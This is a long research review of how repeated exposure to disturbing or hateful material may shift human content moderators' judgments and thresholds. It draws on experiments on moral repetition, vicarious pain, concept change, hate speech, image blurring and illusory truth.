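Because the rating falls with the natural logarithm of the number of viewings, each doubling lowers it by about 0.55 points. Sixteen viewings lower it by 2.2 points, and a thousand would lower it by 5.5 points if the curve held far beyond the data. The borderline joke's drop from 6 to 4 on a ten-point scale in the earlier example would be equivalent to 20 points. However, the headlines described serious misconduct, and people usually habituate faster to mild material, so the ratings of borderline posts might fall further.

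### What carries the effect

Two kinds of evidence point to weaker emotion as the cause. The first is statistical. In the text-message study, repetition lowered anger by 2.08 points, and each one-point drop in anger was associated with a 0.47-point drop in unethicality ratings. The product, about 0.97 points, is roughly two thirds of the total effect of 1.43 points. The acts also came to seem less unusual, which accounted for another 0.25 points. But participants reported their anger and their moral judgments in the same survey, so the milder judgments could have caused the lower anger, or something else could have caused both.

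When Effron told participants to base their judgments on reason rather than emotion, the moral repetition effect disappeared. This is encouraging for moderation, since a written policy also asks people to set their feelings aside. However, Effron's participants had just read the instruction, while a moderator has to follow the policy for hours at a time.

Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, found another way to remove the leniency. Their five experiments had 3,939 participants, and each repeated headline came from a different news outlet or social media user. Repetition usually dulled emotion and made judgments milder. In one experiment, participants were also told that over a million people had reacted negatively to each repeated transgression. Repetition still dulled their emotions but no longer made them more lenient. A moderator who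 constantly hears that a kind of content is unacceptable could similarly become numb to it without becoming more tolerant.

Imagining an audience did not weaken the moral repetition effect in one of the experiments in the online supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation*. Brady and Effron asked some participants to imagine that their ratings would appear on social media, which they expected to reduce the effect. Repeated acts scored 3.9 points lower than new ones in this group and 2.3 points lower among people who expected privacy, though the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Imagining an audience is a weak test of being checked by a quality analyst who can lower a moderator's pay, but the result gives no reason to assume that checking prevents the effect.

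### From one story to a whole category

Moderators mostly see new posts, while all of these experiments repeated the same wrongdoing. Several of Brady and Effron's experiments used different headlines about each transgression, and their results show that the effect extends somewhat beyond repetition of the exact wording. The table compares the size of the effect in different versions of the experiments.

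| Experiment | Participants | What was repeated | Change in rating, out of 100 | dz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effron, two experiments combined | 1,261 | The same headline, within one session | −3.1 | 0.25 |
| Pillai and colleagues | 607 | The same headline, over 15 days | −1.4 | 0.12 |
| Brady and Effron, supplementary experiment 1 | 1,003 | The same wrongdoing, in headlines from different outlets | −1.9 | 0.11 |
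| Brady and Effron, supplementary experiment 2 | 807 | The same headline, shared by different users | −3.1 | 0.15 |

The effect was smaller with different headlines than with an identical one, as one would expect if dulling carries over only partly from one headline to another. But the two supplementary experiments also used different kinds of source, so the wording may not explain the difference. Neither tested whether reading about one company's cruelty to animals makes another company's cruelty seem milder, which is the kind of carryover that matters most for moderators. The parents' age limits suggest that leniency can carry over to new scenes, but perhaps for reasons other than dulled emotion.

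Even a small shift could matter across a large queue. In the two supplementary experiments, the standard deviation of ratings was about 23 to 25 points after allowing for differences between people and headlines, so a drop of 2 or 3 points is roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. If the rater in the earlier example raised their criterion by that much, from 1.0 to 1.1, they would miss 184 harmful items instead of 159 and wrongly flag 1,221 harmless ones instead of 1,428. This assumes that moral ratings translate directly into decisions, which these experiments did not test.

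### Judging other people's pain

Pain researchers have asked whether seeing a lot of suffering changes the response criterion, which makes their experiments unusually relevant to moderation. In 2004, Prkachin, Mass and Mercer showed people different amounts of strong pain, then asked them whether faces showed pain. The more strong pain people had seen, the more conservative their criterion became, meaning that they needed more evidence before they would say someone was in pain.

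Coll, Grégoire and colleagues (2016), in *Repeated exposure to vicarious pain alters electrocortical processing of pain expressions*, repeated the comparison while recording brain activity. One group first watched faces in intense pain and another watched neutral faces, then both did the same pain detection task. The group that had seen intense pain was again more conservative, and in particular less likely to say that moderate expressions showed pain. This fits the expectation that exposure mainly affects borderline items.

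In the brain recordings, an early response called the N170, which is associated with recognizing faces, was the same whether or not people had seen intense pain. The late positive potential, a slower response that tends to be larger for emotionally important images, was weaker in the exposed group when they looked at faces in pain. The exposed group seems to have processed the faces normally at first and then found the pain less striking.

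The exposed group's weaker late response suggests that the pain looked milder, or at least less important, to them. Their decisions alone could not have shown this change. The change may not have caused their conservative decisions, since exposure could have produced both separately.

Quick yes-or-no answers might also reflect caution that disappears when people have time to think. In *Repeated exposure to others' pain reduces vicarious pain intensity estimation* (2016), Grégoire, Coll and colleagues therefore showed each expression for longer and asked how intense the pain was. In their first experiment, healthy adults who had watched clips of intense pain gave lower estimates than those who had watched neutral faces, so the shift appeared in deliberate severity ratings as well as in yes-or-no decisions.

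Their second experiment added a group that watched frightened faces. If seeing distress dulled people's reactions generally, these faces should have lowered their pain estimates too. The faces should have had little effect if people were only comparing moderate pain with the intense pain they had just seen. There was a hint of a similar bias after fear, but the fear group's estimates did not differ from the neutral group's, and the researchers advised caution. So the experiment does not settle whether comparison or general dulling explains the bias.

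The main limitation for moderation is that participants watched faces for one session, whereas moderators work for months with videos of real violence. The researchers mainly wanted to explain why clinicians underestimate patients' pain, which clinicians also do for other reasons. Still, pain experiments provide the clearest laboratory evidence that exposure to suffering can raise the threshold for recognizing it.

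### When harmful items become rare

A person's threshold for judging something harmful can also move when harmful items become more or less common. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people a long series of dots ranging from blue to purple and asked which were blue. In one experiment, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, people began calling purple ones blue. Levari and his colleagues use the term prevalence-induced concept change for this widening of a category when examples of it become scarce.

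Levari and colleagues found the same pattern with material closer to a moderator's work. As threatening faces became rarer, people increasingly judged neutral faces to be threatening. When unethical requests became rarer, people started objecting to harmless ones. The effect persisted even when people were warned about it or paid to resist it. Daniel Gilbert, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2018) that people whose job is to reduce something may find it hard to know "when their work is done".

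If software removes the most obvious violations before people see them, the remaining queue contains fewer clear violations. Reviewers might then start removing posts they would once have allowed. Similarly, a reviewer who moves to a queue full of severe material might become more lenient. Either change could happen even if the reviewer's feelings stayed the same and they had not seen much disturbing material overall.

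Concept change is also the opposite of what would maximize accuracy. In the earlier example, the most accurate criterion depends on how many harmless items there are for each harmful one:

best criterion = 1 + ½ × ln(harmless items ÷ harmful items)

The most accurate criterion is 1.0 when half of the items are harmful. It rises to about 2.4 when 6% are harmful, because a doubtful item is then much more likely to be harmless. Someone who widens the category as harm becomes rare is lowering the criterion, when raising it would make their judgments more accurate. They would wrongly flag more harmless items, but they might also catch some harmful ones that a more accurate judge would miss.

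Other researchers have often found that people raise their criterion when targets are rare, and so miss more of them. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of experts and novices looking for cancerous blood cells, describes both this effect and the opposite one as reliable. Which one occurs can depend on whether people are told after each decision if they were right. They may learn from this feedback how rare the target is, which would lead them to raise their criterion.

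*How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online experiment with images of skin lesions, supports this account. Volunteers became more conservative about calling a lesion diseased when disease was rare and they received feedback, and they stayed more conservative in the next set of images. Without feedback, they tended only weakly to widen the category, and the effect was not statistically significant. The researchers found no sign that expertise changed these results, but their measure of expertise was crude.

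How far concept change extends to social judgments is also in doubt. In *Report #11*, Svoboda and Metskas (2024) reran a study of how the share of thin bodies affects young women's judgments of body size. They criticized the original paper for not discussing how non-significant results on two of its hypotheses affected its overall claims.

Moderators receive some feedback, but usually on only a sample of their decisions and often much later. Their situation falls between the two kinds of experiment, so whether they would become stricter or more lenient as harmful material became rare is hard to predict. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of visual search experiments, describes one way to counteract leniency. Researchers inserted short bursts in which targets were common and participants got feedback on every answer. Participants became more willing to report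 targets, and remained so when targets became rare again. A company could try the same thing by adding batches of known violations to a queue that contains few, although that would expose its moderators to more of the material that may be harming them.

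## Experiments with hateful speech

Research on hate speech, like most of the experiments with films and headlines, has mainly measured how bad something seemed, not what people would do about it. One important exception is *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025), which asked people both how hateful a post was and whether to delete it. Participants rated later posts as less hateful than the first one, yet were more willing to delete them.

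### Polish surveys and a student experiment

Researchers who say that hate speech desensitizes people often cite *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018), which reports two Polish surveys and an experiment. All three studies measured how offensive participants found hateful statements and how prejudiced they were against the targets. Participants did not have to decide whether a statement should stay online.

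In the first survey, 1,007 adults rated six hateful statements about Muslims or LGBT people on a seven-point scale of offensiveness, according to The Journalist's Resource (2017). They also said how often they came across such speech and whether they would accept a member of these groups as a neighbour, a co-worker or a relative. People who reported more exposure found the statements less offensive, and people who found them less offensive were more prejudiced. Soral and his colleagues concluded that exposure increases prejudice by lowering sensitivity.

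But among people who were equally sensitive to hate speech, those who had seen more of it tended to be less prejudiced, and the researchers could not explain why. A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose each step up in exposure lowers sensitivity by 0.3 points, and each point of lost sensitivity raises prejudice by 0.4 points. Each step then adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 points of prejudice through lost sensitivity. If each step also goes with 0.10 points less prejudice for some other reason, the total increase is only 0.02 points, and people who see a lot of hate speech are hardly more prejudiced than people who see little. One possible reason is that people with gay or Muslim friends notice more hate speech and are also less prejudiced.

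The surveys cannot show what causes what. People who don't mind slurs may spend more time on forums full of them, in which case the insensitivity came first. Political views could affect both where people go online and what offends them. Estimating how much of exposure's effect passes through sensitivity doesn't solve this, because the researcher has to assume the order of causes first. People's reports of their own exposure also depend on their sensitivity, since someone who sees nothing wrong with a remark may not count it as hate speech.

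The experiment is better evidence of cause, because the researchers controlled what people read. They showed hateful forum comments to 39 students and harmless ones to another 36. (The groups add up to 75, though the paper's abstract gives 76.) The students who had read the hateful comments then rated such comments as less offensive than the other students did, and were more prejudiced. But the researchers did not control the students' sensitivity, so they still could not establish that lower sensitivity caused the prejudice. According to The Journalist's Resource, the rated comments were the same ones the first group had already read, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would judge new posts.

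In the second survey, of 682 adolescents, the researchers tested the rival explanation that teenagers who see a lot of hate speech come to feel that society has no rules. *How Verbal Aggression Transforms Into Prejudice*, a summary from the International Society for Research on Aggression, reports that lower sensitivity explained the link with prejudice and this feeling did not. That is only weak evidence against normalization, because a teenager can believe that society has rules and still think they allow slurs. In fact, Soral, Liu and Bilewicz (2020), in *Media of Contempt*, found that frequent social media users in Poland saw anti-Muslim hate speech as more normal than did people who got their news from traditional media, and that this partly explained their greater prejudice. However, they asked people where they got their information, not how much hate speech they saw.

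### A quarter of an hour in a brain scanner

Pluta, Mazurek and colleagues (2023), including Soral and Bilewicz, looked for numbing in the brain. For *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms*, they scanned 30 Polish adults. Half of them read derogatory comments about Arab and Muslim migrants. The other half read comments about politics and the economy, which were also often negative but did not attack a minority. The comments came in four blocks, about 14 minutes in all. After each block, participants read short stories about Polish or Arab men, and in half of the stories the man got hurt.

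Among people who had read the hateful comments, the right temporoparietal junction, a region involved in working out what others think and intend, was less active during painful stories than during painless ones. The other group showed no such difference. The effect did not depend on whether the injured man was Polish or Arab, which suggests general numbing rather than hostility towards one group. The numbing was only partial, because the comments made no significant difference in the regions that usually respond to other people's pain.

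The participants did not clearly report feeling less empathy either. On a four-point scale, empathy for men in pain averaged 3.23 after hateful comments and 3.55 after neutral ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.213). An experiment with 15 people in each group will usually miss a difference of this size, nearly half a standard deviation, so the ratings neither confirm nor contradict the brain result.

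Pluta and her colleagues' result bears on moderation only indirectly, because they did not ask anyone to judge hateful content. Activity in one brain region is also weak evidence that hateful comments make people think less about what others intend. If the comments do have this effect, moderators might find it harder to tell a sarcastic quotation of a slur from a sincere one, which would lower their discriminability regardless of any change in their threshold.

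### Attempts to repeat the effect

Two newer experiments tested whether this desensitization carries over to unfamiliar statements. In *Reclaimed Homophobic Hate Speech Backfires* (2026), Puchała, Bilewicz and Świderska asked 489 heterosexual Poles to evaluate what they believed was software for cleaning up noisy recordings. According to Petrova's *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds* (2026), some participants heard neutral remarks about gay people and others heard an anti-gay slur, which the researchers said came from either a pride parade or an unspecified public gathering. Everyone then rated new recordings of ordinary anti-gay hate speech.

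Conservatives and moderates who had heard the slur in the pride setting found the new recordings less offensive than did those who had heard neutral remarks. There was no significant effect among liberals. A second experiment, with 242 conservatives, gave the same result. So dulling can spread from one hateful statement to another, at least for some people and within a single topic. The results also suggest that moderators with different politics might change by different amounts after reviewing the same queue. Petrova's explanation is closer to normalization than to habituation, since conservative listeners seemed to take the slur's use at a pride event as a sign that such language was generally acceptable.

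Maren Langenkamp used a different design in her University of Oslo thesis, *When Hatred Becomes Mundane*. She showed Americans half of a set of offensive statements and then had them rate the whole set in random order. They did not rate the familiar statements as less offensive than the new ones, which is surprising given the moral repetition effect. But they rated statements near the start of the session as more offensive than later ones. General dulling could explain both findings, because it would lower ratings of new and familiar statements alike, though participants might also have been getting used to the rating scale.

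The largest experiment to borrow Soral's procedure found no desensitization. *Social media users experience more political hostility* (Bor, Marie and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up study in which 864 Americans, more than ten times Soral's sample, saw a series of hostile messages. The study then measured how much online hostility participants felt people like them had suffered, and seeing the messages did not reduce this. It is not a direct replication, because Soral measured a different outcome. Someone could find a particular insult milder and still remember being insulted just as often.

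Michał Bilewicz co-wrote the 2018 paper, the brain study and the pride parade experiments, so much of the positive evidence comes from one circle of researchers. A wider review, *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025), combined results from 55 studies published up to 2021. It gives more support to the claim about prejudice than to the one about sensitivity. In experiments, exposure worsened attitudes towards the targeted groups by about 0.41 standard deviations, though the 95% confidence interval ran from almost zero to 0.82. Exposure increased neither support for hateful content nor negative emotions about it. The result for emotions does not show desensitization, which would require negative emotions to fall.

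### Eight posts in a moderator's role

Munzert and his colleagues ran their study in early 2019 with 1,390 Germans and 1,232 Americans from online survey panels. They created fictional social media exchanges in which one user made a statement and another answered with a potentially hateful message. The messages were about women, Muslim immigrants or one of two political camps, and ranged from "Women are just different from men" to calls for killing. Each participant saw eight messages, for a total of 20,976 judgments.

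Participants rated each message's offensiveness and hatefulness on five-point scales. They then chose whether the platform should do nothing, delete the post, stop the sender from writing to the recipient, or ban the sender temporarily or permanently, and they could select several actions at once. They had no policy to apply, so their answers reflected their own opinions of what a platform should allow.

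Participants were more likely to want the platform to act against the kinds of posts they rated more hateful. On a 100-point scale, they rated extreme calls for violence 42 points more hateful than moderate discrimination, and they were 55 percentage points more likely to want action against them. But many participants found a post hateful and still wanted the platform to leave it alone. About 60% called "Women should be punched in the face" very or extremely hateful, while no more than 52% wanted the platform to delete it.

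During the session, participants rated the second to eighth posts as less offensive and less hateful than the first, but were more likely to choose deletion for them. Munzert and his colleagues interpreted the lower ratings as a sign of desensitization, but they had not measured emotion, so the ratings could have fallen without participants' emotional reactions weakening.

A moderator could come to rate posts as less hateful and still remove more of them. Suppose a participant initially deletes any post that seems at least 60 points hateful, so one that seems 58 points hateful stays up. Later in the session, a similar post seems only 55 points hateful, but the participant deletes it because their threshold has dropped to 50. This participant would seem desensitized to an experimenter who recorded only ratings, and stricter to one who recorded only deletions.

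Another part of the study also found that ratings could change without a change in decisions. Before the task, some participants read that the government was cracking down on online hate, some read that civil society groups were fighting censorship, and the rest read neither. Each message lowered hatefulness ratings by 2 or 3 points. The researchers suggested a comparison effect, in which thinking about hate speech in public debate made the posts seem less extreme. Yet the message about the government had no detectable effect on what people wanted done about the posts. The message about censorship made Americans 7 percentage points more likely to want no action, but had no such effect on Germans.

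Munzert and his colleagues also tested whether the task changed people's views on free speech. Half of the participants gave their opinions on four statements before seeing the posts, and the other half afterwards. Support for letting people express opinions that others find deeply offensive was 8 percentage points lower among those asked afterwards (95% confidence interval 4 to 12). Support for an internet without government censorship was 4 points lower, but only because of a drop among the German participants, and a Bayesian analysis slightly favoured no effect. All the effects were below a quarter of a standard deviation. The Germans also became less likely to support an anti-Muslim slogan, whereas Soral's students had become more prejudiced after reading hateful comments. Perhaps judging hate speech affects people differently from only reading it.

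### Why ratings fell and deletions rose

The odd result may come from the first post alone. Participants had just read a warning that some messages might be "unpleasant or repugnant", but had not yet seen an example. They may have reacted strongly to the first post but hesitated over an unfamiliar list of punishments. If so, ratings and deletions should have shifted after the first post and then stayed about the same, whereas if exposure was gradually changing people's judgment, the shift should have continued over several posts. A few practice posts would remove most of the first-post effect.

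People also had to learn how to use the scale. Someone who rates the first insult "extremely hateful" has no higher rating left when the next post calls for murder, so they may become more sparing with high ratings. Langenkamp's participants could have done the same. But this explains only the ratings, because people who had merely changed what they meant by "very hateful" should have deleted the same posts as before.

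The moderator's role may itself have led to the extra deletions. Munzert and his colleagues had predicted that judging posts would make hate speech more salient as a problem and people less tolerant of it. Participants who are asked several times what the platform should do may also start to feel that it should do something. But salience alone should also have made the posts seem worse, and they seemed milder. The role combined with either scale learning or real desensitization could explain why the posts seemed milder while deletions increased.

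Everyone in the exposed group both read hateful posts and judged them, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The researchers could have separated them by having another group judge eight harmless posts before a hateful one. If that group also became quicker to delete, the cause would be the judging rather than the hate. The same problem affects the result on tolerance of offensive opinions.

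Deletion is also only one of the actions on the list. A participant may have banned the first sender without also ticking deletion, then chosen only to delete later posts. Deletions would then increase without the participant becoming any stricter. The same problem arises in a real moderation queue if an auditor counts removals but ignores bans.

### From eight posts to years of work

A moderator at TikTok's target of 172 videos an hour gets through eight in less than three minutes. Any effect of the first post or of learning the scale would end within a moderator's first morning, so neither could explain a change in their third year. The moderator's role might have a more lasting effect, but training and a written policy could strengthen or weaken it. Munzert's participants also read only text, could skip the task and never saw graphic violence, and nobody checked their decisions. The study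 shows that ratings and removal decisions can diverge, but not whether they do so in experienced moderators, or in which direction.

The study has one rough measure of longer exposure. Participants who said they had been targets of online hate speech, or had seen others attacked, were no more likely to want sanctions than other participants. Langenkamp likewise found no link between previous exposure and offensiveness ratings. But Munzert's questions allowed only yes or no answers, which put someone who once saw a nasty comment in the same group as someone who sees hundreds a week, so a real effect of heavy exposure could easily go undetected.

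In *Too much of what?*, Meerson, Koban and Matthes asked about frequency instead, surveying Austrians twice in 2023, about two months apart. Barr, summarizing the results for the University of Vienna, reports that people who often saw incivility, such as vulgar language, became less supportive of moderating it. People who often saw discriminatory statements or threats still wanted platforms to act. People who often saw any of the three also became more likely to answer back in comments or messages. This was still a survey, so something other than exposure may explain the pattern, but the pattern fits the prediction that people habituate faster to mild material.

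## Experiments in mock and live moderation

Munzert's participants judged eight short texts. Other researchers have given volunteers work closer to a moderator's shift, with graphic images, a written policy and dozens of decisions in a row, and a few have run experiments with working moderators. Most were testing whether a change to the job, such as blurring the images, would protect the worker, so they measured mood, anxiety and unwanted memories carefully but hardly measured judgment.

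### A shift of 32 images

Psychologists at Flinders University in Australia run a content moderation simulation on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in detail in *No evidence of protection*. Participants read guidelines based on Facebook's rules and answer six practice questions. Anyone who gets more than two wrong cannot continue. The rest then judge whether each of 32 images breaks the rules and, if so, which rule. Sixteen are clear violations, such as a dead body. Eight are debatable, such as a person at gunpoint, and between 38% and 90% of people in earlier studies called them violations. The remaining eight break no rules, though four could look grim at first glance.

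Afterwards, participants read a neutral article for five minutes and press a key whenever one of the images comes to mind uninvited. Psychologists call these memories intrusions. Participants also rate their anxiety and mood before and after the task.

The simulation upsets people. In McDonough's study, average anxiety rose from 9.3 to 14.3 on a scale from 6 to 24, and negative mood rose from 12.4 to 17.6 on a scale from 10 to 50. Participants averaged nearly 10 intrusions in the five minutes, although about a quarter had none and one had 135.

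The Flinders team also showed the simulation to 14 real moderators, who said it reflected their work accurately. But only 13 of McDonough's 202 participants had any moderation experience. Each participant saw 24 disturbing images, slightly fewer than the 30 or so graphic videos that TikTok's London moderators estimated they saw each day, so the simulation resembles one day of the job at most.

### Whether deciding makes it worse

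Deciding what to do with a disturbing image takes more thought than glancing at it, because the moderator has to work out what it shows. That extra thought might make the moderator more likely to remember the image. *The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation* (2026) reports three Flinders experiments testing this idea.

In the first experiment, 222 people judged either the content of the images or their composition. Those who judged content had fewer intrusions and rated their intrusions as less unwanted and less intense. The second experiment repeated the comparison with 225 people and found no differences. In the third, 221 people either judged the content or only looked at the images. Negative mood rose more among those who only looked, but the groups did not differ in anxiety or intrusions.

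Making decisions about content therefore does not seem to add to the distress of seeing it. It may help a little, but the benefit appeared on different measures in the first and third experiments and not in the second, so it could be due to chance. The Flinders team compared how people felt but not what they decided.

### Greyscale and blur

Facebook lets its moderators blur images or remove the colour. The Flinders team tested both options in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026). They randomly assigned 309 people to moderate greyscale, blurred or unmodified images. All three groups became about equally anxious and unhappy. The blur group had slightly more intrusions than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. People in this group said they had put a lot of effort into imagining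 the missing details, which may be why blurring did not help.

In a second experiment, 365 people chose a format for themselves. Only 16% chose greyscale and 14% chose blur. Half of those who kept the original images said they wanted their decisions to be accurate. People who chose a modified format fared no better on mood, anxiety or number of intrusions, and they found their intrusions more distressing. People who dislike graphic images are more likely to avoid seeing them clearly, so the formats may not have caused the distress.

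Decisions hardly differed between image formats. Out of 14 clear violations, participants in the first experiment correctly flagged an average of 13.6 when the images were unmodified, 13.5 when they were blurred and 13.4 when they were in greyscale. But the researchers had adjusted the blur in advance so that people could still tell what was happening, and scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a difference to appear.

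The researchers also excluded anyone who missed more than three of those 14 violations, and anyone in the first experiment who flagged even one of eight harmless images, such as a soldier on a stretcher with no visible injuries. This is a sensible way to remove careless participants from a study of mood, but it is a serious problem for a study of judgment because it removes the people with the most unusual thresholds. It also leaves no wrongful flags on the harmless images, so nobody can calculate a response criterion from them.

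### Earlier results at Google and on Mechanical Turk

Two earlier studies had more encouraging results. *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) tested greyscale and blurred images in live review queues at Google. Moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks, then either greyscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people) for another two weeks. Positive mood increased with greyscale and decreased with blur, which moderators found frustrating. Negative mood did not change significantly in either group.

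*Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) reports that the Google moderators still flagged the most violent and extreme images effectively when viewing them in greyscale. This is reassuring only for those images, because a shift in judgment should appear mainly in borderline ones.

Das and colleagues tested image blurring with workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker sorted nine images into sexual, graphic, safe or other. Some saw the images unblurred and others saw them with a fixed blur. The rest started with a strong blur that they could reduce with a slider or remove from small areas by clicking or hovering the mouse. Workers then said how they would feel if this were their job.

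| Display | Accuracy compared with unblurred images | Would feel emotionally drained | Would feel burned out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unblurred | – | 40% | 40% |
| Medium fixed blur | 11.5 points lower | 30% | 32% |
| Strong fixed blur | 26.9 points lower | 19% | 16% |
| Strong blur with slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to reveal | 1.6 points lower | 51% | 46% |
| Strong blur, hover to reveal | 0.4 points higher | 18% | 21% |

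A strong fixed blur protected workers emotionally but made them much less accurate. Hovering had nearly the same emotional benefit without a loss of accuracy, and Das and colleagues recommended it. None of the accuracy differences between the adjustable displays and the unblurred images was statistically significant, and workers took about as long with every display. The exhaustion figures are less reliable because the percentages suggest groups of only 30 to 40 people, and these people were predicting how they would feel after looking at nine images.

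The accuracy scores also do not show what kind of mistakes the workers made. Blurring an image hides evidence of harm, so it should reduce discriminability. But one worker might respond to the uncertainty by flagging anything that could be a wound, while another might flag only unmistakable wounds. Das and colleagues asked workers whether they would approve each image for Facebook, which is closer to a removal decision, but calculated accuracy from the categories alone. They had also removed ambiguous images from the set.

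### Why the results differ

None of the three studies found that greyscale or blur significantly reduced negative mood. They differ mostly on positive mood, which improved with greyscale at Google and with the slider on Mechanical Turk, but with neither format at Flinders.

Control over how images are displayed may explain part of this. The Google moderators could switch any image back to colour, and Das's workers could uncover as much of each image as they needed. Lewitzka's participants had to use one format for the whole task, even when they had chosen it. The slider improved positive mood compared with unblurred images, which fits this explanation. But clicking also gave workers control, and it left more of them expecting to feel drained.

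Expectations could matter too. The Google moderators had spent two weeks with ordinary images, so they knew what had changed and could guess why, whereas each participant in the first Flinders experiment saw only one format. But expectations can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the second Flinders experiment who chose greyscale or blur mostly did so to soften the images, and still felt no better. Each group of Google moderators was also compared with itself, so a milder queue in the second fortnight could also explain their improved mood.

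### Imaginary glass

Some guides for journalists recommend imagining bulletproof glass between oneself and the screen. McDonough and colleagues asked 100 participants to do this during the simulation, while another 102 moderated as usual. Imagining the glass made no significant difference to anxiety, mood or the number of intrusions (9.4 on average with the glass and 9.9 without), and it did not make participants feel further away from the images.

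The intrusions were somewhat milder in the glass group. Participants rated them 4.8 out of 7 for vividness, compared with 5.6 in the other group, and also found them less unwanted and less intrusive. The differences in vividness and unwantedness would probably survive a correction for testing eight characteristics. However, the researchers interrupted only the glass group, three times, to remind them of the instruction, and these pauses might have helped as much as the glass. McDonough and colleagues concluded that nobody should recommend the technique to moderators.

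Forty participants said the glass had helped them, yet their anxiety rose by 6.2 points during the task, compared with 3.7 points for the sixty who said it had not. Lewitzka and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Most people who chose greyscale thought it had reduced the impact of the images, but their mood and anxiety were no better than other participants'. A moderator's opinion of a tool is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its effect, perhaps because those who find the material hardest are also the most eager to believe that something is protecting them.

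### Softened text

Text is harder to soften than an image because the harm comes from what the words mean. A blurred insult is either still legible or impossible to judge. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes a moderation system that rewrites the text instead. One of its four features hides which group is being attacked, so that moderators who belong to that group are less likely to feel attacked themselves.

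Softening comments to protect moderators also changes the evidence they judge. Hate speech rules usually protect some groups and not others, so a moderator may need to know whether a comment is about Muslims or supporters of a football club. A softened comment may also seem less severe because its wording is milder. If a moderator using such a system became more lenient, an auditor would have to show them some comments in the original wording to find out whether their threshold had changed.

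### Pleasant pictures that backfired

Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022), in *Awe Versus Aww*, tried to improve moderators' breaks rather than the material they reviewed. They recruited 387 people on Mechanical Turk, nearly all of whom had worked or volunteered as moderators. Participants judged offensive and acceptable posts (400 in the paper's description of the method, 200 in its abstract) and got a 30-second break after every 20. During the breaks, they saw baby animals, beautiful landscapes or just the words "Take a break!"

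The pictures did not reduce stress, fatigue or distress. Among people with more than two years' moderation experience, those who saw pictures ended the task more tired and more distressed than those who saw only the words. Their distress was higher by 0.64 standard deviations with pictures of animals and 0.77 with landscapes, which is a large difference for this kind of study. Less experienced moderators showed no significant difference.

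Cook and her colleagues suggested that the pictures reminded experienced moderators of the innocence they were trying to protect, which made the work feel more draining. Another possibility is that a picture of a kitten makes the next racist post seem worse by contrast. If so, pleasant breaks might make moderators stricter, but the researchers did not test this. They also did not measure distress before the task. An error in the survey prevented proper random assignment, so participants chose between three links with nearly identical names, and the groups of experienced moderators may have differed from the start.

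*Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* reports the opposite result from an online experiment and two user studies of video moderation. Placing positive videos between the others reduced moderators' negative emotions, as did turning the footage into a cartoon. Cook used text and still pictures, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but they leave it unclear whether companies should show moderators images of kittens during breaks.

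In Cook's experiment, people with very different amounts of moderation experience judged the same posts under the same instructions. The paper compares their stress, fatigue and distress, but not which posts they removed. Comparing their hits and wrongful flags could show whether experienced moderators had a different criterion from newer ones. Any difference could not be due to their having judged different posts, but it could still arise because people who stay in moderation differ from those who leave.

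### When false claims start to seem true

In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested how exposure at work affects the judgment of 199 professional moderators at a global moderation company, most of them from India and the Philippines. The illusory truth effect is the tendency to find a claim more believable when one has seen it before. Moderators who had come across false claims while moderating later believed them more. Prompting moderators to consider whether the claims were accurate countered the effect.

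Four of the eight authors worked at TaskUs, an outsourcing company, and another worked at Google. This gave the researchers access to real moderators as participants, which most psychologists in this field lack, but both companies also have an interest in finding that a cheap prompt solves the problem.

The prompt's success is a little surprising, because general warnings seem to do little. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* pooled earlier experiments and found an effect of 0.34 standard deviations when researchers warned people before the first reading that some statements might be false, and 0.44 when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Cues about whether a particular statement was true or false did change the effect. A prompt to consider accuracy may work because it makes moderators evaluate each claim as they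 read it, whereas after a general warning they still read passively.

A moderator who starts to believe a false claim might leave it up the next time it appears. If previously seen falsehoods become more believable and the moderator judges other claims as well as before, discriminability falls. But Lin and his colleagues measured belief, and a moderator who believes a claim might still remove it because the policy lists it as misinformation.

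Their result is also about truth, not harm. The moderators became more accepting of specific claims they had already seen, while desensitization would have to affect their judgments of posts they had never seen. An accuracy prompt can also direct moderators to the facts, but there is no equally clear standard for how cruel a joke is. The closest equivalent to an accuracy prompt for harm is Effron's instruction to rely on reason instead of emotion, but Lin and colleagues did not test anything similar on moderators.

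### What it would take to measure the threshold

The Flinders simulation could measure a change in the response criterion with small changes to its design. An experimenter could show half of the debatable images before the graphic ones and half afterwards, swap the halves for some participants, and have a comparison group work on harmless images for the same length of time. Participants would also have to judge enough harmless images, and the experimenter could not exclude those participants who misjudged some of them.

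An experiment could detect a large shift fairly easily. Suppose people flag a debatable image half the time before exposure. If their criterion rose by half a standard deviation, as in the earlier example of a rater moving from 1.0 to 1.5, they would flag it about 31% of the time. An experimenter would need roughly 100 judgments per group, or 25 people judging four images each, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is closer to the effect of repeated headlines, would lower the rate only to about 46%. Detecting that would take about 2,500 judgments per group, or more than 600 people judging four images each. Both sample sizes should be somewhat larger in practice, because judgments by the same person tend to resemble each other.

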